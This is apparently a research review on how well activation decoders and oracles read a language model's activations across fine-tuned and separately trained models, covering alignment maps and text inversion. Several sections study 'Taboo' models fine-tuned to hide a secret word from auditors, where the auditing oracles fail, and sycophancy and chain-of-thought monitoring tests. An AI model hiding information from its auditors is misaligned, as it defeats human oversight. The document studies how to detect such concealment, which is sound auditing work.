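They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"). They made four versions for each word by varying whether the model gave hints or refused to help, and whether it trained on Taboo data alone or on an equal mix of Taboo data and ordinary chat. They then trained a separate oracle on each of these 20 models and one on the original Qwen3-8B, using the same training questions for all 21. The table gives the results for subjects that gave hints and trained only on Taboo data. A semantic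 match also includes words closely associated with the hidden word.

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A Taboo model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A Taboo model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was therefore bad at finding "leaf", though it could often still find "moon". When reading models fine-tuned to hide both words, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Every oracle did worse on subjects that had learned to refuse, and the differences were smaller, but training on the matching subject still gave no reliable advantage.

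The reason may be that the oracle was trained on the usual activation-oracle questions, which have nothing to do with the secret. Every activation from the "leaf" model is roughly h + d_leaf, where d_leaf is a trace of the secret, but "leaf" is almost never the right answer to a training question. The oracle therefore does better in training if it learns to ignore d_leaf, and it would then keep ignoring it when an auditor asks for the secret.

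Other measurements by Bersia and Gaintseva fit this explanation. Even when the oracle answered wrongly, a probe could identify the secret word from the oracle's late-layer activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the oracle's LoRA correction from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the secret word's probability than removing it from any other range of layers. The fault therefore seems to be in how the oracle turns the information into an answer.

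This is the closest available test of how much drift reduces accuracy, but it doesn't isolate that effect. The retrained oracle may have gained some accuracy from training on the subject's new activations and lost much more by learning to ignore the secret. Asking each oracle ordinary questions about the fine-tuned subject, such as whether a review is positive, would measure the effect of drift more cleanly, because there would be no secret to ignore. The published comparison covers only the secret word, for a single original model.

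The oracle trained on a Taboo model with a different secret had been exposed to the changes that Taboo training causes, and nothing in its training would have led it to ignore this particular word. It still scored 23 points below the oracle trained on the original model. This also suggests that, for light fine-tuning like this, the old decoder isn't limited by its unfamiliarity with the new activations.

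The 94 per cent is much higher than the 21 per cent for the Gemma copies, but the two tests differ in several ways. The Qwen subjects in the table were fine-tuned without ordinary chat, which probably left a stronger trace of the word. The activations also came from the subjects' replies, some of which contained hints that could have revealed the word.

Retraining can help when it rewards the right answer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two autoencoders further on activation differences from six Taboo models, mixed with word analogies, and added a reward for naming the secret word. On seven Taboo models with other secret words, the share of descriptions that named the correct word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. The autoencoders had never trained on differences before, so these gains may come from learning to read a new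 kind of vector rather than from adapting to drift. Together, these gains and the result for oracles suggest that what the training rewards matters more than which copy supplies the activations.

### Heavier fine-tuning

Nearly all the subjects so far were lightly fine-tuned with LoRA. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder on a few other relatives. One was trained with LoRA for a single pass over a small set of preferences to make its tone more human, and three had learned to give harmful advice. FVE did not change significantly for any of them.

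The original autoencoder, however, reconstructed the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct too poorly to be usable. That model's developers had continued pretraining the base Qwen2.5 model on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and then trained it to follow instructions. A decoder can therefore fail to transfer between models that share a pretrained ancestor.

The Coder model isn't a fine-tuned version of the model the autoencoder was trained on. The two share a base model, but each had its own instruction tuning, so the differences between them include two sets of changes. The Coder model is also only one case. No test covers the range between a small LoRA correction and trillions of tokens of further training, so we don't know how quickly a decoder's accuracy falls as fine-tuning gets heavier, or whether it falls gradually or all at once.

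The Coder result also doesn't show why the decoder failed. The extra training may only have changed the directions that represent familiar concepts, which an alignment map could correct, or it may also have changed which distinctions the model represents.

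## Does aligning the two representation spaces restore the lost accuracy?

Belinda Li et al. come closest to testing whether alignment removes a separately pretrained decoder's disadvantage. They trained Llama-3.1-70B twice on the same labels to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the starting values of the projections that convert the smaller model's vectors for the larger one. Better starting values closed most of the gap on held-out SAE features, just over half on full activations, and about two-fifths on activation differences.

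### One decoder with two sets of projections

In one run, the projections started as random matrices. In the other, the researchers first fitted each projection by minimising the distance

‖h_decoder − Π_ℓ h_subject‖

over tokens of ordinary web text, where the two vectors are the two models' activations for the same token. They then trained the projections and the decoder on feature descriptions as before.

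Each random matrix turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into one of 8,192, and one can almost certainly recover the original numbers from the result. Both runs therefore gave the decoder the same information in different coordinates. The decoder's size, prior knowledge and training labels were also identical, so this is a cleaner test of alignment than any comparison between Llama and Qwen.

The 70B model trained with LoRA, so the fairest same-model comparison is the Llama-3.1-8B decoder that also trained with LoRA.

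| Test | 70B, random projections | 70B, fitted projections | Llama-3.1-8B on itself | Share of gap closed | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out features, judge | 63.9 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 84% | 1.9 |
| Held-out features, simulator | 39.5 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 93% | 0.4 |
| Full activations | 12.6 | 33.8 | 50.6 | 56% | 16.8 |
| Activation differences | 12.2 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 39% | 13.4 |

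The remaining gap is small enough on held-out features to be mostly noise, but it is large on full activations. There, even with fitted projections, the 70B decoder scored below untrained SelfIE (43.3) and below the baseline that copies the nearest feature's label (38.9). On differences, it scored about the same as both.

These results partly fit the earlier suggestion that Qwen failed on full activations because it had learned codes for single features but couldn't interpret their sums. If so, alignment should help more with full activations than with single features. It did, adding 21 points for full activations and 10 points, by the judge's scoring, for single features. But alignment added only eight points for activation differences, which are also sums of features.

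The comparison may overstate the benefit of alignment, because LoRA left the random projections largely random. Qwen also used random projections but was fully fine-tuned. It scored higher than the unaligned 70B model on held-out features (70.3 from the judge) and full activations (21.1), and the same on differences. Full fine-tuning may therefore have produced some of the same improvement as fitting.

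The fitted projections were also crude, so a better map might have recovered more of the lost accuracy. They had no constant term, and the objective, as written, pairs layers with the same number, although layer 16 is halfway through the 8B model and only a fifth of the way through the 70B one. The 17 points still missing on full activations could be due to poor alignment, a problem that alignment can't fix, or both.

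### Do more similar models make better decoders?

Belinda Li et al. propose that a decoder's accuracy depends on how similar its activations are to the subject's. They measure similarity in two ways. The first is the average dot product of the two models' activations for the same token and layer:

s₁ = E[⟨h_decoder, h_subject⟩]

The printed formula doesn't divide by the vectors' lengths, but the results are percentages, which makes sense only if the vectors were scaled to length 1. The measure is then the cosine similarity.

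The second measure uses the subject's SAE features. For each feature v, it compares how strongly the two models' activations point along v on each token of a text:

s₂ = E[corr_t(⟨h_decoder, v⟩, ⟨h_subject, v⟩)]

If v is the subject's direction for city names, the correlation is high when both models' activations point along v on the same words.

| Decoder | Dot product | Feature patterns | Held-out features, judge | Full activations | Activation differences |
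|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 93.7% | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 88.6% | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projections | 21.5% | 54.3% | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

On full activations and differences, the decoders rank in the same order by score as by similarity to the subject. Across these four, the correlation between the dot product and the score on full activations is about 0.97. The main exception is the simulator score on held-out features, where the 70B model scores highest of the four despite its low similarity.

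Four decoders are too few to establish a relationship between similarity and accuracy. If there were none, the two rankings would still match one time in 24. The tests don't independently confirm the relationship either, because they all use the same four decoders.

The decoders also fall into two groups. Two close relatives of the subject score above 85 per cent on both measures, and two separately pretrained models score well below that. Any other trait that distinguishes the relatives would therefore correlate with accuracy about as well. For instance, they share nearly all of the subject's training text and probably most of its factual knowledge. In the Gemma experiment, the instruction-tuned model read the base model's features better than the base model itself did, so greater similarity does not always mean greater accuracy.

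### Why 0.1 per cent doesn't mean different content

It would be easy to conclude from Qwen's 0.1 per cent that it represents almost nothing in the way Llama does. But an exact copy of Llama with rotated coordinates, like the rotated model described earlier, would score about the same. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a vector and a randomly rotated version of it are nearly always close to a right angle. Their cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of

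1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

The second measure has the same problem. If R is the rotation, the rotated copy's own direction for city names is Rv, and using that direction would give a perfect match:

⟨Rh, Rv⟩ = ⟨h, v⟩

The measure uses the same vector v for both models, so it compares ⟨Rh, v⟩ with ⟨h, v⟩, which are largely unrelated. Qwen's two scores therefore show that its coordinates differ from Llama's, but not whether the content differs.

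The table also mixes two kinds of measurement. The values for Qwen describe the subject's raw activations, while those for the 70B model describe the activations after a fitted projection, because the raw vectors have different lengths and can't be compared directly. Qwen would probably score much higher with a fitted projection, but Belinda Li et al. fitted projections only for the 70B model. Fitting one for Qwen would be a useful test, because Qwen would then have aligned coordinates without sharing the subject's developer or training data.

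### Do separately trained models have similar structure?

Some measures of similarity ignore rotations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first computes how similar each pair of texts is within each model, then compares the two sets of similarities. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change these similarities, so it doesn't affect the score. Neighbour overlap measures whether a text has the same closest neighbours in both models.

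In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representation spaces agree more. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, alignment maps should work better between larger and more capable models.

Later work disputes how far this convergence goes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recalculated the scores to account for the similarity expected by chance. Neighbour overlap still rose with model size, but most of the rise in CKA disappeared. That would mean larger models are more alike in which texts they place close together, but not in how they arrange the texts overall. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the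 rise in CKA when applied to the best match among many layers. They conclude that whether the overall arrangements converge is still an open question.

A high CKA score can also have little to do with what the models learned. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so much of the similarity must come from the architecture. The trained models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input.

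*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some of the learned similarity is also fairly shallow. Three of the four models it tested reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. We would expect this if the models had mostly learned which words tend to occur together.

The most direct evidence about rotations comes from *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026), which aligned five models from four organisations using only rotations. At the final layer, searching another model's activations found the right text with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93. So separately trained models can have very similar structure in different coordinates, and a raw dot product would miss the similarity. But the method didn't work in the middle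 layers, where activation decoders usually read, or on mathematical and logical notation.

### How much information survives a map between models?

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested maps between the activations of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained 42 maps, one in each direction for every pair of models, on about 1,000 conversations. To predict a layer of the second model, the map takes a weighted average of all the first model's layers, with weights that depend on the input. It then converts the result with a linear projection and a small neural network.

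The researchers tested each map on 300 new prompts by checking whether a converted activation was closer to the second model's activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other prompt. The maps succeeded 81 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the relative sizes of the models, compared with 0.3 per cent for guessing. A version that used only one layer, at the same relative depth, succeeded 69 to 76 per cent of the time, and separate linear maps for each pair of layers succeeded 54 to 63 per cent of the time. Flexible layer matching helped most when the two models came from different families. The one-to-one pairing that Belinda Li et al. used for the 70B model may therefore have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

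Picking out one prompt among 300 varied ones may require only its general topic. Sudakov and colleagues ran a harder test, using a probe trained to detect when a model is hallucinating an answer to a trivia question. They applied one model's probe to another model's converted activations, and the average area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.66 and 0.69. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Conversion seems to preserve a prompt's topic better than it preserves information about whether a particular model is hallucinating.

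The results for the other methods show that a map's success at finding matching texts is a poor guide to whether a tool built for one model will work on another. For models of similar size, a method based on optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total cost, found the right prompt only 3 per cent of the time, while the version with layers at the same relative depth found it 73 per cent. Yet their AUCs on the hallucination test were almost identical, at 0.642 and 0.646.

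Steering vectors also transfer between models, at least within a family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues took vectors that change the language of a reply and moved them between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with an affine map. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama-3-8B with vectors from models with one and three billion parameters. It fitted its own map using only the unembedding vectors, which turn a model's final activation into scores for each possible next token. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to the originals.

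Success with steering vectors is limited evidence that a map preserves activations well enough to read them. A steering vector represents one broad change, such as switching from English to French, and adding it leaves the rest of the model's activation in place, so it can work even if the map distorts many other directions. A decoder that reads a full activation needs the map to preserve many directions at once.

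Generating text through another model's output layer is a harder test of an alignment map than classification, because a small inaccuracy in the map can change one token and so affect everything after it. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) used an affine map to convert one model's second-to-last activation so that another model's unchanged output layer could choose the next token. The text was coherent for model pairs with high similarity and incoherent for those with low similarity.

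Maps may also fail on unfamiliar text. *NinaXander* (2026) connected unchanged models from different families through a shared space and reached a correlation of 0.901 between corresponding layers, but performance fell sharply on Wikipedia text, which was outside the training domain. Qwen failed similarly on unfamiliar kinds of vector.

*NinaXander* also discusses why a working connection doesn't prove that two models share content. Earlier researchers had successfully connected networks trained on images with networks trained on birdsong. A connecting layer trained on the final task can produce inputs unlike any the second network normally receives, as long as they lead to the right answers. The projections that Belinda Li et al. trained for Qwen are open to this objection. The fitted projections for the 70B model are less open to it because they were first trained to imitate that model's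 own activations.

A small experiment posted on an internet forum fits the general pattern. It used a linear map to transfer a probe for sports news between models of one to three billion parameters. The probe was 97 per cent accurate when transferred within the Llama family, but only 71 per cent accurate when transferred from Gemma to Qwen. The experiment tested one pair of models within a family and one pair across families, so it adds only weak evidence.

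### A close fit that the second model couldn't use

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) found that a map can fit very well by the usual measures and still produce activations that the second model can't use. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two small models with the same tokens and architecture. The converted activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own, and the map explained about 88 per cent of the variance after the vectors were scaled to the same length.

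They then gave both models 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning and inserted the smaller model's converted activations into the larger model. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| What the researchers did to the larger model's activations | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Reinserted its own activations | 8.8% |
| Added a small amount of the converted activations | 9.3% |
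| Replaced them with the converted activations | 0.3% |
| Replaced them with converted activations of the right length | 0.8% |
| Replaced them with converted activations from the wrong questions | 0.6% |

Adding a small amount of the converted activations to the model's own produced a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing the model's activations with the converted ones almost eliminated correct answers. The converted vectors were far too short, averaging 0.85 in length compared with about 69 for the model's own, but correcting their length barely helped. Converted activations from the right question worked no better than those from the wrong one.

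A cosine similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, which leaves an error about 23 per cent as long as the activation itself. If a large part of every activation is the same for all texts, the part that distinguishes one question from another may be no bigger than this error. The map could then get most of that distinguishing part wrong and still reach 0.97, because it gets the shared part right.

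The failure to improve on the baseline is weak evidence against sharing reasoning between models, because the smaller model may have had no useful reasoning to pass on. The larger model answered only 35 of the 396 questions (8.8 per cent) correctly without help, and it did no better, at 8.3 per cent, when the smaller model passed on text instead of activations. The collapse after replacement is more informative, although it comes from one pair of small models, one pair of layers and one linear map.

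This result is compatible with the Patchscopes experiments, where affine maps worked well between two larger Pythia models, because the tasks were different. The Patchscopes experiments replaced only one token's activation in a short prompt, while Zhang and Xin replaced the activations for a whole passage and needed the model to continue reasoning from them. Describing an activation falls between these tasks, because the decoder has to interpret one or a few unfamiliar vectors but can compute everything else normally.

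Training the decoder can also compensate for an imperfect map. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the alignment stage alone improved Qwen's answers modestly. Qwen came close to Llama's scores only after the second stage, which also trained the decoder. This stage also taught the decoder what typical answers look like, which can raise its score even if it extracts no more information from the activation.

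## How much of a decoder's score needs the activations at all?

A decoder can answer a question correctly by recovering the text the subject was processing and answering from that text. Researchers call this text inversion. If a decoder recovers the words "United States" from an activation, it can answer "dollar" from its own knowledge, whether or not the subject had connected the country with its currency. An auditor who already has the text learns nothing about the subject from such an answer.

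An activation depends only on the subject's weights M and the text x up to that token:

h = F_M(x)

A test can therefore show that a decoder reads more than the text only if the right answer can change while the text stays the same. Many of the tests described so far don't meet this condition.

### Scores from the text alone

Millicent Li et al. tested Llama and Ministral on the six factual relations without activations. They gave the unmodified model the original text and the question, and applied the same scoring rule as before. The LIT decoders in the table read activations from their own model, averaged over layers 1 to 15.

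| Relation | Llama, LIT | Llama, text only | Ministral, LIT | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Food and country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Athlete and position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Product and company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star and constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
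| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On average, Llama did as well from the text as its decoder did from activations, and Ministral did better from the text than its decoder did. Llama's tie depends on weighting every relation equally, so that 36 foods count as much as 1,344 athletes. When relations are weighted by their number of examples, the LIT decoder is ahead for Llama, 0.71 to 0.66, but the text is still ahead for Ministral, 0.69 to 0.66. The 20-token limit may also favour LIT, because unmodified chat models often write long replies and LIT training teaches short ones.

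The text-only baseline has indirect access to the subject's activations, because Llama computes the same ones when it reads the text. The LIT decoder may therefore have used some of what the subject computed, even if it only ties with the baseline. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues make this point about a similar baseline in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They trained a copy of the subject on the questions used to train an activation oracle, but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. In one early run, the copy did about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence.

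### Rebuilding the text from activations

The text-only baseline shows that the text is enough to answer the questions, but a decoder receives activations instead of the text. Millicent Li et al. therefore tested whether it could recover the text from the activations. They trained models to reproduce the input from layer 15 activations, using a collection of 8.8 million web passages. An unmodified Llama or Ministral then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. BLEU measures how many short runs of words the rebuilt text shares with the original, and identical texts score 100.

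| Activations | Model that rebuilds the text | BLEU | Accuracy from rebuilt text | Accuracy of activation decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, from Llama | Llama | 95.46 | 0.64 | 0.61 (LIT) |
| All, from Ministral | Ministral | 95.88 | 0.68 | 0.63 (LIT) |
| One, from Llama | Llama | 6.47 | 0.26 | 0.10 (Patchscopes) |
| One, from Llama | T5-Base | 13.34 | 0.31 | 0.10 (Patchscopes) |
| One, from Ministral | Ministral | 3.49 | 0.22 | 0.09 (Patchscopes) |
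| One, from Ministral | T5-Base | 4.38 | 0.22 | 0.09 (Patchscopes) |

With all the activations, the rebuilt text matched the original almost word for word, and the answers from it were as good as those from the original. A LIT decoder could therefore get its whole score by inversion, although the experiment doesn't show that it does. A version of Llama trained on the LatentQA questions did worse from the rebuilt text, scoring 0.54, mainly because its score on athletes' sports fell to 0.39.

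A single activation preserves much less. In one example, T5-Base got the type of sentence and the year right but changed Pizza Hut Park to the Emirates Stadium. Its text still gave three times the accuracy of Patchscopes with one attempt, and came close to the 0.38 that Patchscopes reached with 32 attempts. The score was highest on sports (0.49) and currencies (0.44) and lowest on constellations (0.05), as we would expect if the rebuilt text kept the general subject and lost particular names. Natural language autoencoders, which also usually read one activation, make similar mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions.

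In the same results, T5-Base, a much smaller Google model with a different architecture, rebuilt text from Llama's activation better than a fine-tuned Llama did. The two had different training code and settings, and both scores are low, so T5 isn't necessarily a better decoder in general. But the result shows that a separately pretrained model, given millions of passages to train on, can learn to recover text from Llama's activations at least as well as Llama can. That makes it more likely that Ministral failed to read Llama's activations because it had too little training.

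### What a same-model lead measures on these tests

Suppose that a decoder works only by inversion. Let q be the share of cases in which it recovers the country's name, and k its accuracy once it has the name. If it never guesses correctly without the name, its score is

score = q · k

At layer 15, Llama's decoder scored 0.78 on currencies from Llama's activations, and Llama's accuracy from the text is 0.82, so q would be about 0.95. Ministral's accuracy from the text is 0.85, but it scored 0.00 from Llama's activations, so its q would be zero. Under this assumption, Llama's entire lead comes from getting the name through. Even without the assumption, Ministral knows most of the currencies, so it fails because the name doesn't get through.

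The comparison is still informative about representation spaces, because a decoder can recover the name only if it can use the subject's coordinates. But it can't show whether the same-model decoder reads anything about the subject beyond its input. It also gives an auditor little reason to prefer an activation decoder, because Ministral averaged 0.68 from the text Llama was processing, higher than any decoder in this test scored from activations.

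The same caution applies to the near-tie between Qwen3-4B and Llama in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. Every question there is about a short text that the adapter first learned to pass on, so the near-tie may mean only that the adapter passed on most of the recoverable text.

Another response is to make inversion an explicit step. The method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) first reconstructs the text from the activation and then answers questions from the reconstruction. A user can check the reconstructed text before relying on the answer, but if that text is wrong, the error may come from the reconstruction step rather than the activation.

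### Tests designed to rule out text inversion

Activation oracles may be especially likely to rely on inversion, because about 600,000 of their million training examples train them to predict words near the activation. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on three tasks where they expected nearby text not to help. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, summarises the results as "at or near chance on all three".

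The first task was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the subject wrote it. The oracle kept writing 10 or 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369, and it failed even on 1 + 1. In one version it received activations for the whole problem, so it could have recovered the problem and solved it, and its failure there was also a failure at inversion. The researchers note that the oracle may have ranked the right number high among its candidates, but they didn't check this rigorously.

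For the sycophancy task, they chose moral dilemmas on which Qwen changes its answer when the user states a preference. Its written reasoning then defends the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell these cases from ordinary ones, and its AUC was 0.60 when it read the whole reply. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high. There were only ten prompts of each kind. If each supplied one score, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 would be

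√(21 / (12 × 10 × 10)) ≈ 0.13

and 0.60 could easily be chance.

The third task used pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, like "That means we only need to", from the subject's reasoning about the complete puzzles and inserted each one into its reasoning about the matching incomplete puzzle, so that only the earlier text differed. The oracle reported missing information for 59 per cent of the phrases in the complete puzzles and 57 per cent in the incomplete ones, and gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54 phrases. It identified what was missing at most once. This is good evidence that the oracle's answers didn't depend on whether the puzzle was complete. It doesn't show that the activations contained that information, because the subject may not represent a missing fact while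 it processes a neutral phrase.

The oracle did somewhat better on a fourth task, explaining why a reasoning model was about to abandon its line of thought. About 10 per cent of its answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that another model could answer from the preceding text, about 5 per cent were left. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 examples without changing the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. In one case, the edited reasoning used the last digit to check 17 × 23, and the oracle's answer mentioned digits.

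### Where the oracles did show signal

Jakkli and colleagues also found tasks on which the oracle beat a text-only model, which saw only the tokens the oracle was reading. When choosing among four reasons for a change of approach, the oracle was right 66 per cent of the time and the text-only model 47 per cent, a difference of about three answers out of 15. On predicting the previous tokens in a chain of thought, the oracle scored 0.45 and the text-only model 0.20. On predicting the next tokens, they scored 0.38 and 0.30. The oracle was trained to recover nearby words, so these scores show that it uses the activations but not that it extracts information beyond the text.

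The steering result is harder to explain by inversion. The researchers added a "pirate" vector to the subject's activations, too weakly to change its reply noticeably. A model reading the reply reported nothing unusual, but the oracle mentioned the sea and a taste for adventure. A steering vector changes the subject's computation directly, so the right answer changed while the text stayed nearly the same. Fine-tuning may add a similarly constant vector to every activation, which could be why oracles do well on models trained to keep a secret.

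### Better training and a broader benchmark

Bauer and colleagues reply that measurement was part of the problem. Oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUC of 0.83. The AUC was higher because the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was right. The bias toward "No" can't fully explain the earlier result, since Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUCs.

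A decoder's score also depends on how many activations it reads. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change its approach, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 from only the last activation and 2.10 from the last 50. With about 20 activations, the oracle matched a text-only Qwen3-8B that had the full context, and with 50 it scored higher.

Their main change was to the training questions. LatentQA's questions are about details of a complicated prompt, which the activations may not preserve, so training on them may teach the oracle to guess. To create replacements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the subject's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations.

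Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests with scores adjusted for chance. Replacing LatentQA with the new questions, and changing nothing else, raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding activations from five neighbouring layers, text generated by the subject model and a stronger injection of the vector raised it further to 0.435.

Some of these gains come from recovering the text rather than information beyond it. One test asks for the subject area of a problem, which an oracle can pass by recovering a few words. The most relevant test gives the oracle activations for identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. The new oracle did substantially better on this test. Recovering the identical tokens isn't enough to pass, but the activations also depend on the earlier text, so an oracle could still pass by recovering some of that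 text.

The improved oracles still often invent details, but agreement among repeated answers helps to identify the reliable ones. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 46.6 per cent overall and 94.3 per cent in the 19.4 per cent of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed. Oracles trained narrowly on difficult reasoning-analysis tasks matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* provides nine tasks for further comparisons, on which language-model monitors and human reviewers often do no better than chance when working from the written reasoning.

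### Which comparisons survive the objection

The clearest way to rule out inversion is to give different subject models the same text. Torrielli and colleagues did this with their Taboo models, and the descriptions named different secret words for identical prompts. Bersia and Gaintseva also included a condition in which the subject wrote controlled or uninformative text. The oracle trained on the original model still often recovered the word from subjects that had learned to give hints, so its success didn't depend on clues in the replies.

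Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of secret, and only the base64 instruction appears in the prompt. An oracle that recovered the encoded string might do the decoding itself, without using the subject's.

| Comparison | Could recovered text supply the answer? |
|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B and 7B describing people and places | Yes, from the name |
| Llama and Ministral on factual relations | Yes |
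| Llama and Qwen3-4B with an adapter | Yes |
| Llama and Qwen3-8B on full activations and differences | In part |
| Llama and Qwen3-8B on held-out SAE features | No, a feature has no input text |
| Oracles on an encoded instruction | Possibly |
| Oracles and autoencoders on secret words | No, when the text contains no clues |

The tests on secret words didn't include a decoder from another model family. Among the comparisons between a same-model decoder and a separately pretrained one, only the one on held-out SAE features clearly rules out help from recovered text, and there Qwen3-8B scored only slightly below the same-model decoder. The much larger gaps come from tests where recovered text could help. For a full activation, a decoder that recovers the topic of the passage can write a description that predicts fairly well where else the vector is active. For a difference between two activations,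 recovering the word that changed would help in the same way. Some of Llama's lead over Qwen on these vectors may therefore come from recovering the text better.

Even the test on SAE features doesn't rule out an advantage from shared knowledge. The same problem affects natural language autoencoders. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its verbalizer starts from the same base model as the subject, and that its experiments don't distinguish information read from the activations from the verbalizer's priors.

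## Does the same-model advantage come from shared representations or shared knowledge?

A copy of the subject represents information in the same coordinates, stores the same facts and processes text in the same way, and any of these could explain its lead over other decoders. To separate them, researchers need decoders that share only some of these properties with the subject. They can fine-tune the subject on new facts, so that a decoder built from the original model has nearly the same coordinates but lacks those facts. They can also withhold the activation and measure how much of the lead remains.

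### Subjects that know invented people

Millicent Li et al. used the first method. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and Li et al. fine-tuned the subject model on these 36,000 texts. In the test, the subject model processes only "My name is" and the person's name, and the decoder has to complete a phrase such as "The favorite sport of x". Text inversion would therefore recover the person's name but not their country or favourites.

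The dataset has three versions, which differ in how much a decoder could guess from the name.

| Version | Name | Country | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket | Scrabble |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing | Ticket to Ride |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball | Lexical Read |

In the first version, the facts fit the stereotypes associated with each name. The second version keeps the same names but shuffles the facts among them, so stereotypes no longer help. In the third, both the names and the facts are made up. The table below gives the fraction of correct answers for Llama, averaged over the six attributes. The text-only model is an ordinary Llama that receives the name and the question.

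| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the first version, the LIT decoder did much better than the text-only model, but this is weak evidence that it was reading what the subject had learned, because the text-only model's replies often ran past the 20-token limit. In a check with swapped labels, Millicent Li et al. took the subject that had learned the shuffled facts and scored the decoder's answers against the original, stereotyped ones. The average score was 0.40, and the score for countries was 0.94. The decoder's answers therefore matched facts this subject had never learned about ten times as often as they matched the facts it had learned. The decoder even scored higher here than it did with the subject that had learned the stereotyped facts.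 It evidently recovered the name and answered from its own associations with it.

The Patchscopes score of 0.12 on shuffled facts comes mostly from the number of attempts. When the researchers asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times and accepted any correct reply, it averaged 0.08 without being given any activations.

The zeros on the fully invented version are harder to interpret. The subject had learned the facts, since it produced between 50 and 92 per cent of the right tokens, depending on the attribute, when given the start of a sentence such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". The original Llama produced none. Millicent Li et al. suggest that the decoders may be limited to their own knowledge of the world. However, "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention sport, and the subject may retrieve the sport only when the text makes it relevant. If so, no decoder could find the answer,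 because the activation wouldn't contain it.

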